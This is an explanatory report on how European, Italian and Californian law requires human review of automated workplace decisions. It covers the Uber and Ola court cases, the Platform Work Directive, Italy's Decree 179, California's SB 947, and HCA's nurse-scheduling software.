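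The other two cases depended on how much the software affected drivers. In the second Uber case, the court found that the drivers had not adequately explained why being automatically matched with passengers had a legal or significant effect on them. It took the same view of Ola's systems for assigning trips, detecting irregularities and profiling drivers' earnings. It decided differently about Ola's penalties, because the software deducted money from drivers for rides it classified as invalid, without human involvement, and this affected their rights under the contract. Ola therefore had to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision, in enough detail for drivers to check whether the decision was correct and lawful.

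Oddly, the rulings together meant that a driver could demand an explanation of the logic if he lost some money over one invalid ride, but not if he lost his whole income, because Uber said that two people had looked at his case.

### The appeal court asks what the reviewers did

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on all three cases on 4 April 2023. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes Uber's defence in the case about closed accounts most fully. According to Uber, a program called ERAF checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of the risk team took the final step. The protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud.

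This time the judges wanted evidence that the team had actually done so for the drivers in the case. For three of the four, they found several things missing:

- an explanation of how the employees had influenced the decision
- any sign that Uber had contacted the drivers or let them give their side
- examples or figures showing that the team spoke to drivers after a first warning and only then decided whether to close the account
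- clear information about the reviewers' qualifications

The staff worked in Kraków, while most of the drivers were in the UK. The court concluded that the staff's work had not been shown to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. The three decisions were therefore solely automated, and Uber had breached Article 22. WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes the missing examples and figures but says in its closing paragraph that every case involved meaningful human intervention, which contradicts its own account and the other reports.

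The fourth driver lost. He did not dispute that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court found it plausible that a person had intervened. Uber's message to him had also described the conduct in question, while its messages to the others gave no details. An interview is good evidence that someone looked at a case, but weaker evidence that the driver could have changed the outcome, because a reviewer can listen to the driver and still just confirm what the software found.

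Both courts heard about the same software, team and two-person rule, but the appeal court reached a different result because it asked how the review worked in practice. It required the company to supply those details rather than just show that a protocol existed. This is sensible because a driver in London cannot know what happens in an office in Kraków.

In the other two cases the drivers obtained most of the information they wanted about matching, fares and Ola's fraud scores. According to the legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"; Metikoš, 2023), the companies had to disclose the factors in each type of decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola invoked trade secrecy, but the court replied that this might justify withholding some details, not everything.

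However, the judges limited this right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš thinks the GDPR's wording also allows a broader reading, and cites a 2020 case in which Austria's data protection authority granted a request about a partly automated decision. He prefers the Austrian reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. The AI Act's right to an explanation, which legislators added after he wrote, now fills part of this gap.

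### Penalties, a fine and a new claim

The drivers won the appeal but still did not receive an explanation. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the district court found Uber had failed to comply with the ruling in the cases of two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply. Uber again invoked trade secrets and said that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*. The reports mention no liability for the individual reviewers.

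In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically deactivating accounts, following a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, describes two practices that involved no human: temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The court cases instead concerned the final decision on fraud, where Uber could at least cite the involvement of two employees. A suspension takes effect before such employees become involved, and the driver loses income from the first hour.

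Uber told Reuters it would appeal. In Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and, contradicting the regulator, that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions and the other years between 2018 and 2022 that the case covers.

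In a collective action launched in 2026, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when software sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver gets the offer. Its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, cites a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The foundation commissioned the estimate, and no court has tested it. If the claim succeeds, Uber could hardly have a person review every ride offer, since passengers expect a car within minutes. It would have to either show that automation was necessary for the contract and let drivers contest results afterwards, or change how it sets pay and allocates rides.

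### When a score is already the decision

The Amsterdam judges focused on what the reviewers did, but in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a score could itself count as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman who was then refused a loan. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it merely advised its customers, who made the decisions themselves.

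In Case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said that a score that was too low led the bank to refuse a loan in almost every case. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer would have rights only against the bank, which did not know how the agency calculated the score.

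This helps the thirty applicants with unread files, because the ranking determined their result at least as firmly as SCHUFA's score determined a borrower's. They could argue that the ranking was the decision, even though the regional manager signed the list. The ten whose files he read have a weaker case, unless he just followed the ranking. All of them would also have to show that losing a promotion affects them significantly enough. SCHUFA concerned two separate companies, but it would be strange if a firm could avoid the ruling by producing its own scores.

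A second ruling, Case C-203/22 of February 2025, deals with what such a person can learn. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A bare formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have got the contract if her file had contained no unpaid bill. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The Amsterdam appeal judges had rejected a complete refusal to disclose two years earlier, but this ruling adds a way to settle what the company may withhold.

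### Do the rulings encourage token reviewers?

Critics can fairly object that Article 22 rewards a company for hiring someone to click "confirm". If the human role is convincing enough, the ban no longer applies, and the driver loses the rights to contest the decision and learn its logic. He may be no better off, since the outcome is the same and he knows less about it. Uber's success in March 2021 shows the strategy can work.

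The appeal ruling and SCHUFA make it less attractive to employ a reviewer only for legal protection, because that protection is now unreliable. A company has to explain what its reviewers did in the individual case, and a score may count as the decision even if someone signed off on it. The retail chain would do better to keep records of what its manager read, when he departed from the ranking and why.

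That reply does not settle the objection. Companies can learn what judges look for and produce it, for example by holding a short interview before every dismissal. Statistics can also mislead. Reviewers who clear 200 of every 1,000 drivers flagged by the software clearly have some influence, but if they clear only two, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped paying attention. A company could find out by giving reviewers a sample of cases without the software's verdicts and comparing their decisions with those verdicts, but none of these rulings requires such a test. Automation bias makes the problem harder, because a conscientious reviewer may defer to the software while sincerely believing that she agreed with it on the merits.

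Drivers also need the means to bring a case. Those who sued in Amsterdam had the support of a union and a campaign group, Worker Info Exchange, and still took two years to get the finding about Uber's reviewers reversed. A better remedy would be to give workers the same rights whether software made a decision or only supported it, because the company would then gain nothing from a token reviewer.

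### The Platform Work Directive

In October 2024 the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, which covers people who work through apps such as Uber's. Its main rules on automated decisions protect the self-employed as well as employees. Its most direct response to the Amsterdam cases is to require that a human make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Platforms cannot use the GDPR's exceptions for consent and contracts to avoid this requirement.

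The directive separates oversight of the system from review of a single decision. For oversight, platforms must evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years and involve workers' representatives. The people in charge need competence, training and authority, as under the AI Act, but the directive also prohibits platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for overriding an automated decision. This protection would matter to a risk team member who repeatedly refuses to confirm the software's recommendations.

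A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person at the platform. If the platform closes or suspends her account, it must give her written reasons by the day this takes effect. She can then request a review, and the platform must send a reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate her.

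Suspensions will probably cause the most trouble. A platform that receives a credible report of an assault at three in the morning has good reason to block the driver at once, and the directive seems to require a person on duty to do it. Uber can afford that, but a small delivery app would find it harder. The directive also doesn't specify how much a person must do to "take" a decision. Courts are likely to need the Amsterdam approach again, because a platform could formally comply with the same two employees in Kraków.

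Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so in early October it is too soon to say which have met the deadline. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) reports slow progress across the EU. The Czech Republic has published a draft act but expects its key provisions to apply only from 1 January 2027, a month late. Germany had not published a draft by 28 September, three days after its upper house asked the government for a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). *From gig to guarantee*, an undated overview by the law firm CMS, says that Hungary had taken no steps. Delay matters because a driver generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company before national law contains it. British drivers like those who brought the Amsterdam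 cases will not benefit unless the UK adopts similar rules.

### Proposals for all workers

The shop assistant does not work through a platform, so none of this applies to her. In its resolution of 17 December 2025, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, the European Parliament asked the European Commission for a law on algorithmic management that would cover every worker in the EU. The resolution cites a survey in which 27.4% of workers said a computer system allocates their tasks.

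The resolution takes the phrase "human-in-control principle" from the social partners and defines it in more detail than the 2020 agreement did. Employers would have to assign responsibility for oversight clearly and tell workers whom to contact. Whoever reviews decisions would need the authority to override them. A human would always have to decide on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay changes and disciplinary action, and these decisions would also be open to human review.

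Software could still refuse the shop assistant's Tuesday shift, because working time is not among the decisions reserved for humans, although she could demand an explanation and ask for a review. Promotion is not on the list either. She might argue that a promotion would have raised her pay, and the employer could answer that refusing it leaves her pay unchanged. A law would have to settle this point, because many decisions that hold workers back deny them an improvement without changing what they already have.

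Portugal's proposed labour reform, Trabalho XXI, would require human involvement in recruitment, evaluation, discipline and dismissal, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS. But requiring human involvement is weaker than requiring a human decision, and the law professor Teresa Coelho Moreira says the bill does not make clear how a rejected job applicant could challenge an automated decision.

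The Commission does not have to propose the law that Parliament wants, but it must give reasons if it refuses. Parliament made its request subject to an impact assessment and a check on the burden for small firms. In early December 2025, the Commission had already begun consulting the social partners (employers' organisations and unions) on a wider Quality Jobs Act that would include algorithmic management. It scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The EU treaties allow the social partners to respond to such a consultation by negotiating their own agreement, so the signatories of the 2020 text could get another chance to specify which human is in control.

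## Dismissals under two laws of 2026, in Italy and California

While the EU consults on a law about algorithmic management, Italy and California have already adopted rules that cover ordinary employees. Both prohibit employers from leaving a dismissal entirely to software. Italy requires a person to make the final decision, and the dismissal is void if nobody did. California requires a person to corroborate the software's output if the employer mainly relied on it, and the penalty for a breach is $500.

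Italy's Legislative Decree 179 dates from 7 October 2026 and took effect on 23 October, according to *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* on the legal site Studio Cataldi. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 947 (SB 947) on 30 September 2026, but it does not apply until 1 July 2027.

### Italy reserves the final decision to a person

Article 41 of Decree 179 prohibits employers that use AI systems from basing a final decision to start, change or end an employment relationship solely on automated processing. The rule also covers performance assessments and disciplinary measures. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the decision must rest with a natural person who has "effective and autonomous decision-making powers". Employees cannot waive this protection, so a clause in an employment contract that accepts automated dismissal would have no effect.

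"Effective" and "autonomous" seem to cover different failures. A manager has no effective power if he can only forward a recommendation to head office, and he is hardly autonomous if he can reject it but head office reprimands him each time he does. Article 41 therefore comes closer to giving a person final authority than Article 26 of the AI Act, which does not require the human overseer to make the decision about the worker.

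Any decision that breaches the rule, such as a dismissal or a disciplinary suspension, is null and void. A worker can also ask for an explanation of a decision about her. According to a second summary in the National Law Review, a natural person must give the explanation in clear terms and cover the AI system's influence on the decision and the main parameters. The employer must tell workers in advance about the systems' purposes, logic, main parameters and accuracy, the control measures for automated decisions, and any potentially discriminatory effects.

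The labour lawyer Dagnino, in *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro*, points out that Article 22 of the GDPR already led to much the same ban. In his view, Article 41 adds something only where an employer could have relied on the GDPR's contract exception. For example, a company with 20,000 couriers on its payroll can no longer argue that it has too many workers to handle dismissals without automation. Dagnino may understate the change, because the decree makes an unlawful dismissal void, while the GDPR does not specify what happens to one.

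Italy's AI law of 2025 (Law 132) authorised the government to issue decrees, but Dagnino finds no specific authorisation in it for the employment rules. An employer who loses a case under Article 41 could argue that the government exceeded its powers, and Italy's Constitutional Court would have to decide.

The rule largely excludes recruitment. Searching for and selecting candidates does not count as a final decision, even if it ends someone's chances. Dagnino traces this exclusion to requests made at the parliamentary hearings. Software can therefore reject 480 of 500 applicants without breaching Article 41, as long as a person decides which of the remaining 20 to hire. The GDPR and anti-discrimination law still protect the rejected applicants.

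### Risk assessments and a narrow criminal offence

Article 42 makes the employer's general safety duty more specific. Employers must consider AI in their workplace risk assessment if it affects the organisation, pace or methods of work, or decisions about safety. The National Law Review mentions fatigue, stress and excessive reliance on the system's recommendations as risks to examine. Workers must also receive information and training on the risks.

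For a warehouse, this means asking whether a productivity target makes people lift too fast. A worker might use a poor assessment as evidence that the target was unreasonable, though the assessment does not determine whether a particular dismissal is valid. In Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026), the employment lawyer Ugo Ettore Di Stefano warns that if there is an accident, an inadequate assessment can also count against the employer, even in criminal proceedings.

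A separate measure, Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, adds Article 437-bis to the Italian criminal code. As Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And Work* (2026) describes the offence, an employer commits it only if all of these conditions hold:

- the employer uses a high-risk AI system professionally
- it intentionally fails to adopt the human oversight measures for that system
- the failure endangers life, individual or public safety, or the security of the state

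Legal 500 says the offence concerns systems for personnel management, but this may be the law firm's own interpretation for readers who are employers. The draft covered high-risk systems in general and applied to people who design, train, sell or use them. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, reports that the draft provided for one to five years in prison for endangering individuals and two to eight for endangering the public or the state, with lower penalties for gross negligence. On 4 August the government added a separate rule for professional users who intentionally omit oversight, so the penalties an employer faces may differ from those in the draft.

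Rinaldini emphasises that the danger must be concrete, so poor oversight alone is not a crime. Losing a job rarely puts anyone's life at risk, so a manager who approves a dismissal without reading the file would not normally commit the offence. The offence would better fit a company that deliberately leaves nobody in charge of a system that allocates tasks by individual speed, while the system keeps sending an exhausted worker up to the highest shelves. Even then, the company could argue, as with the AI Act's right to an explanation, that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027.

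The draft also made companies liable for the offence under Italy's rules on corporate crime. Rinaldini notes that a company can be liable under those rules even if nobody identifies the individual offender. This matters for AI because the supplier, the personnel department and the line manager may each have played a small part in the failure.

### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California's law is a second attempt. In 2025 the state legislature passed Democratic senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". According to the trade publication HR Dive, the bill covered hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. It would have required written notice to employees and job applicants about the use of automated systems in employment decisions.

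The unions' case was about accountability. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said that "bosses should have souls" and that workers should not become collateral damage of new technology (BenefitsPRO, 2025). McNerney said that more than 550 "bossware" products were already on sale and that some had led employers to fire people by mistake. The number of products does not show how often such mistakes happen.

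Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He said he shared the concern about harm to workers, but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", as quoted in the National Law Review. He also found the restrictions too broad and complained that the bill did not directly address misuse. According to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), he thought forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency already covered some of these uses, though he did not say which. The legislature's record of the bill ends on 2 March 2026 with the veto standing, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

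His objection to the notices was reasonable, since people stop reading notices that arrive for every minor tool. But it was a weak argument against the ban on dismissal by software alone, which targets one kind of misuse. McNerney kept that ban in the new bill.

### What SB 947 requires

The act covers any "automated decision system" that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement and that materially affects people. Spam filters, calculators and databases do not count. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, distinguishes two degrees of reliance on such a system:

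- An employer must not rely *solely* on the system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
- If it relies *primarily* on the output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision, either with the data behind the output or with other relevant information, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations, samples of work or witness interviews.

If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it for the decision. The reviewer can therefore veto the output but does not have final authority over the dismissal, because the employer can still go ahead on other grounds. The act does not require the reviewer to have any particular rank, training or amount of time.

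An employer that primarily relied on the system must give the employee a separate written notice when it tells her of the decision. The notice must disclose that reliance, state that a human reviewed and corroborated the output, provide a human contact, and mention the ban on retaliation. On request, the employee receives a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used.

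California's Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations and order temporary relief during an investigation, and public prosecutors can sue. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. Parties to a collective agreement can opt out if the agreement explicitly waives the act and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. Some aviation and defence work is also exempt where federal rules or contracts require the system.

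### What the new bill left out

McNerney introduced SB 947 on 2 February 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes it as an updated version of SB 7 that responds to the governor's concerns. The union federation backed this bill too, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026) names the federation as the source of the proposal. The new bill drops SB 7's advance notices and its rules on hiring and promotion.

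Legislators narrowed the bill again during 2026. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier versions would have let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of the last 12 months of their data. The final act omits that right to sue and replaces the copy with a description of the data. Legislators also changed "worker" to "employee" and removed most references to "deactivation", the usual term for closing a gig worker's account.

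This is how gig workers lost their protection. The enacted text has no clause that names them, although another commentary in the National Law Review refers to a specific carve-out. They are outside the act because platforms treat them as self-employed. The act defines "employ" broadly, as "to engage, suffer, or permit to work", so a driver could argue that she is an employee, but she would have to win that argument before she could complain about the software.

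Article 41 does not solve the problem in Italy either, because it binds employers and not companies that hire self-employed people. Italy has to protect its platform workers separately, under the EU directive. In July 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Lavoro* reported on a draft decree that repeats the directive's requirement of a human decision and would void any termination made without one.

### A dismissal approved in two minutes

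Suppose a logistics company has one warehouse near Milan and another in Fresno. In both, software scores the pickers who collect goods for orders and recommends dismissal for anyone whose score stays below 80 for four weeks. One picker averages 76. The manager opens her case, looks at the score and approves her dismissal two minutes later. He does not notice that she spent three of the four weeks in the aisle with the heaviest goods, where everyone is slower. The date is 2 August 2027, so both laws apply.

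In Milan, the manager has to make the decision himself, for which he needs more than permission to click "reject". The National Law Review advises employers that he should be able to understand the information behind the score, consider the picker's circumstances and depart from the recommendation. He has missed the one circumstance that mattered. Di Stefano says that a human signature under an algorithm's decision will not be enough, and that the company must show a real process behind it. In Il Giornale del Lazio's *Roma* (2026), Pietro Serbassi, general secretary of the union FAST Confsal, likewise says that a purely formal check does not prevent nullity.

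The picker should already know that the company scores her and roughly how the software works. She can now ask a person to explain how much the score influenced the decision and which parameters counted. If she learns that the system compared her with pickers in every aisle, she has found the mistake.

She can then ask a court to declare the dismissal void. A void dismissal has no legal effect, so she could argue that her job never ended and claim reinstatement and lost pay under Italy's general rules. The summaries of Article 41 mention nullity but not these consequences. The company might also restart the dismissal process and have a manager read the file. If the manager decided to dismiss her after a proper review, she would have to challenge his reasons under ordinary dismissal law.

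In Fresno, the company probably broke the law if the manager looked only at the score, because he corroborated nothing. If he instead spent the two minutes opening her picking log and checking that the figures matched, the company could claim that he corroborated the output with the data behind it, as the act allows. But he would have confirmed only that she was slow, without asking why. A stricter court might find that the score is misleading because it ignores the heavy aisle, and that a manager who could not have noticed this did not really review it.

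The picker learns from the written notice that a human corroborated the output. The notice need not name the manager or mention that he took two minutes. She can ask for a description of her data, which may show that the system used her picks per hour and idle time. The act does not entitle her to an explanation of the threshold or of how the score led to her dismissal. A notice under SB 947 does not replace any notice required by California's separate rules on warehouse quotas.

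She can complain to the Labor Commissioner, who could order temporary relief to keep things as they are during the investigation. According to the National Law Review's commentary, she could also sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act, but could not claim lost wages or compensation for distress under SB 947. Even proof of a breach might not save her job, because employment in California is generally at will, so an employer can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason.

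| | Milan | Fresno |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's task | Make the final decision, with real power to reject the recommendation | Corroborate the score, if it was the primary basis |
| What the picker learns unprompted | How the systems work in general, before she is scored | That the company primarily relied on a system and a human corroborated it |
| What she learns on request | How AI influenced the decision, and the main parameters | A description of her own data |
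| What she can seek | A ruling that the dismissal is void | Action by the Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor; a $500 penalty per violation |
| Can she give up the protection? | Not by consent | Yes, through a collective agreement that meets the act's conditions |

### What the courts will have to settle

Neither law sets a minimum time for review, and the time spent is only evidence of whether the review was adequate. Two minutes may be enough for a manager who has already discussed the picker's results with her. If company policy forbids him to depart from the score, even a two-hour review is worthless. An Italian court could follow the Amsterdam appeal judges and ask what the manager actually did.

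It is also unclear whether Article 41 covers every score. It applies to AI systems, which the National Law Review contrasts with fully automated systems that follow predictable rules and do not learn. If the score is just picks per hour divided by a target, the company could argue that it used no AI. Dagnino adds a further limit by linking the ban to some of the systems on the AI Act's high-risk list, but this should not exclude the picker, because her score evaluates her performance. The GDPR would still apply to a simple formula, but it lacks the decree's express rule on nullity.

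California's definition is broader, since it includes any process derived from "data analytics". Disputes there will more likely be about the word "primarily", which the act does not define. A company with a productivity score, an attendance score and a manager's rating could say that none of them was the primary basis. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* reports on a lawsuit in which current and former Meta staff claim that the company used keystroke monitoring, data on their use of AI and algorithmically assisted rankings, among other things, to choose people for redundancy. No court has yet ruled on those claims.

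This uncertainty also gives an employer a reason to deny that it relied on the system. If it says the score was only one factor, it owes the picker neither a notice nor a description of her data, and she may never discover that a score existed. The act partly corrects for this by placing the burden of proof on the employer once someone shows that it used a system to make the decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

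This clause is poorly drafted. It starts with a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and ends with a "disciplinary or termination decision", apparently because legislators missed one of the words they meant to replace. The company could argue that the burden does not shift for a dismissal. The picker would answer that the clause makes little sense unless it covers dismissals, and her reading seems better.

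### Employers' objections

Employers mainly complain about cost. In *Automated Decision-Making System, Tech Displacement Notification Bills Clear Senate* (2026), the California Farm Bureau objects to new compliance requirements and potential legal liability. The California Hospital Association opposed SB 947 through a coalition, according to its *Bill Tracker*. Italian employers will have to document who decides and why, and Di Stefano advises them to revise their contracts with software suppliers so they can explain decisions in time.

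These costs are real but easy to exaggerate for dismissals. If the logistics company dismisses 60 pickers a year and a proper review takes an hour, the reviews take 60 hours of managers' time, which costs little compared with recruiting and training replacements for people dismissed by mistake. The Italian rule may cost more because it also covers performance assessments, and a large employer carries out thousands of those.

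The complaint about notices for harmless tools has less force against SB 947 than it had against SB 7, because an employer now has to send a notice only after a disciplinary decision or dismissal that relied primarily on a system. A notice that meets the act's requirements also replaces similar ones under most other state laws. But if the picker had known about the score in her first week in the heavy aisle, she could have asked someone to correct it while she still had a job. Italian workers receive information in advance, which is more work for employers but gives workers a chance to prevent such mistakes.

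### Workers' objections

Workers have good reason to call California's remedies weak. At one violation per dismissal, a company that unlawfully dismissed 100 people would owe $50,000 in civil penalties, which a large employer could treat as a running cost. A federal bill, the No Robot Bosses Act, would let people sue for their actual losses or for up to $20,000 per violation, rising to $40,000 if the violation was wilful or repeated. According to the National Law Review, the bill is unlikely to advance.

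Defenders of SB 947 can reply that the Labor Commissioner can act without a worker paying for a lawyer, and that courts can order an employer to stop a practice and pay legal costs. The act also mentions punitive damages, although in a confusing sentence about injunctions. This is a fair answer for a practice that affects hundreds of people, but one picker who has lost her wages depends on an official taking up her case. Italy's remedy suits her much better, if she can afford to go to court.

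Serbassi worries instead that managers will hide behind AI when making difficult choices, or will carry out its recommendations because they lack the means to question them. He considers continuous training the decisive safeguard. Training would help a manager who does not understand the score, but it would not give more time to one who has to approve 90 cases in a morning.

Leaving out recruitment is harder to defend. Hiring may need a lighter check than dismissal, because nobody could read every one of thousands of applications and losing a chance at a job is less serious than losing an income, but it still needs one. A company could have a person read a random sample of rejected applications each month. Avvenire notes that the EU classifies this kind of screening as potentially high-risk, and that it is unclear whether Italy's right to an explanation extends to job applicants. The 480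 applicants may therefore find it harder than the picker to learn the reasons for the software's decision.

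## Hospital nurses and AI scheduling and alerts

In many American hospitals, software draws up nurses' rosters, as it does for shop assistants, and a badly staffed shift can harm patients as well as staff. Neither of the new laws in Italy and California requires a person to decide who works each shift. Other software warns nurses that a patient may be getting worse. Nurses are subject to the schedule but are supposed to oversee the alerts, so a nurse may need someone else to override the schedule and may also have to defend her own decision to override an alert.

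### How AI Now studied nursing

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, opens with the story of Susan, a composite of several nurses. She arrives for a 7 p.m. shift that she had asked not to work. All week she has looked for someone on the staff who could override the scheduling system, and found nobody. By the end of the night she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI. Because Susan is a composite, her story shows what nurses complained about but is not evidence that one nurse went through all of it in a night.

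El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Mexican newspaper article, describes research by Wells and Park, who held eight focus groups between April and June with 16 registered nurses from six states, then a workshop in September with about 60 nurses. They compiled an inventory of AI tools from the focus groups and from industry and news sources, and refined it after the workshop. They left out older scores that only add up points under fixed rules. They closely examined the scheduling tool Timpani, the camera-based patient monitor Oxevision, and charting software from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. None of the nurses they interviewed had used Oxevision.

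All the participants belong to National Nurses United, a union that campaigns against the way hospitals use AI. Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot tell how common these experiences are, or whether for-profit hospitals differ from others. HCA Healthcare, the chain that uses Timpani, objected that the comments of 16 union members are not a reasonable measure of the tool. HCA is right, but a few interviews can still raise the question of who in each hospital can change the schedule, which the company could answer by listing names.

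### What Timpani decides and who sets its rules

HCA, the largest hospital chain in the United States, developed the nurse scheduling software Timpani with the data company Palantir. HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), an article in the company's own magazine, dates the launch to 2023, at nine sites. More than 130 hospitals now use Timpani. The software forecasts staffing needs 30 days ahead and combines the forecast with nurses' skills, their preferences and scheduling rules. It compares millions of possible schedules and picks the one that scores best for the unit. The schedule determines how many nurses work each shift, which ones, and how experienced they are as a group.

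HCA says its clinical and nursing leaders led the design, while Palantir contributed a software platform and engineers. Palantir has emphasised that customers are responsible for their data, policies and decisions. By both accounts, the rules are HCA's. Ben Spears, who leads the product's development, says his team first asked staff at a Florida hospital what they wanted, and nurses asked for a better mix of experience and licences on each shift. The nurses influenced the rules, but HCA decided which of their requests to build in.

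An early description by MEDITECH, a supplier of hospital records software, lists costs among the factors the schedule balances, along with patient demand and staff requests. HCA's spokesperson, Harlow Sumerford, rejects the claim that the company designed Timpani to reduce staffing at patients' expense. Both statements could be true. Any program that weighs cost against demand needs to assign some value to an extra nurse on a day that looks quiet, and whoever sets that value has more influence over staffing on such days than a manager who later changes one nurse's shift. Nurses have not been able to check that value, and according to the union, HCA has refused its requests for information about the technology.

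### Who can change a shift

HCA says nursing leaders make the final decisions and can change or override a schedule when patient care requires it. Nurses can request changes and swap shifts in an app. At a Tennessee hospital, nurses were worried about machine errors, so their director, Chesaney Leach, told them she would review the schedules herself.

A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom Wells and Park call Luke, gave a different account. He said that nobody at his facility can alter a published schedule. A team in Nashville controls it, and staff can reach that team only through the app. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), a summary of an investigation by the magazine Wired, reports that some local managers could edit the schedules at first. They now have to flag problem shifts to the Nashville team, which reviews appeals without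 speaking to anyone involved. This change may explain part of the conflict, since Leach's account is from April 2025 and may describe the earlier arrangement.

But HCA has since repeated its position, in wording that suggests another explanation. If managers can override a schedule only for the sake of patient care, they could act on a nurse's warning that Sunday is short of staff, but perhaps not on a nurse's request for Tuesday off for a medical appointment. Final authority would then depend on the reason for the request. The union National Nurses United goes further. Its press release *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand ‘Palantir Out!’* claims that Timpani removes local managers from staffing decisions altogether and replaces them with an anonymous office.

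A manager with the power to change a schedule also needs time to find its problems. In 2023, HCA staff said the software had cut the time spent making a schedule from 10 to 20 hours a month to one hour, according to *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules* in Becker's Hospital Review. In a unit where 40 nurses each work 13 shifts a month, one hour would allow about seven seconds for each of the 520 assignments. That is enough time to spot an empty night shift, but probably not to notice that all four nurses on a Thursday are beginners.

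### What 98% means

The 98% success rate that HCA often cites was, in 2025, the share of requests not to work ("red days", in HCA's terms) that the schedule honoured. In its reply to Wells and Park, the company applied the same percentage to shift preferences in general. The figure for days off neither confirms nor refutes the complaint of Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a union leader. She told Wired that she had asked for 50 specific shifts over four months and that the software gave her different ones more than half the time.

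HCA told Wired that it schedules nurses to work on an average of 1% of their red days. At that rate, a nurse who marks five red days a month has a 45% chance of having to work at least one of them within a year, if these assignments fall at random. At a 2% rate, the chance is about 70%. Lee Barker, another union leader, said that less than a year after Timpani arrived, practically every nurse at a Missouri facility had been assigned a red day. That would put the facility's rate above the average, but not necessarily far above it. Barker and Retzloff also say that when Nashville denies an appeal, attempts to swap the shift succeed only about half the time.

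Michael Schlosser, an HCA executive, wrote in July 2026 that Timpani had reduced managers' scheduling hours and the use of expensive contract nurses, and had improved retention. Nurses report longer waits and delayed care. Retzloff recalls shifts when she had to delay treating the sickest patients to guide inexperienced colleagues. At a protest in Tampa on 2 December 2026, the union presented a survey of 256 nurses who use Timpani. The nurses said it made understaffed shifts and a poor mix of skills more likely, according to WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026). The survey measured union nurses' opinions and did not compare staffing levels before and after Timpani was introduced.

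HCA's staffing records could settle the matter if the company has kept them. Angelique Russell, a former data science manager, sued HCA in July 2026, alleging that it fired her for raising concerns. She claims that HCA routinely deleted the data Timpani uses to build schedules, so nobody could audit how well it worked. HCA had not responded in court when Wired published its report. If she is right, even HCA's executives would struggle to explain an individual schedule.

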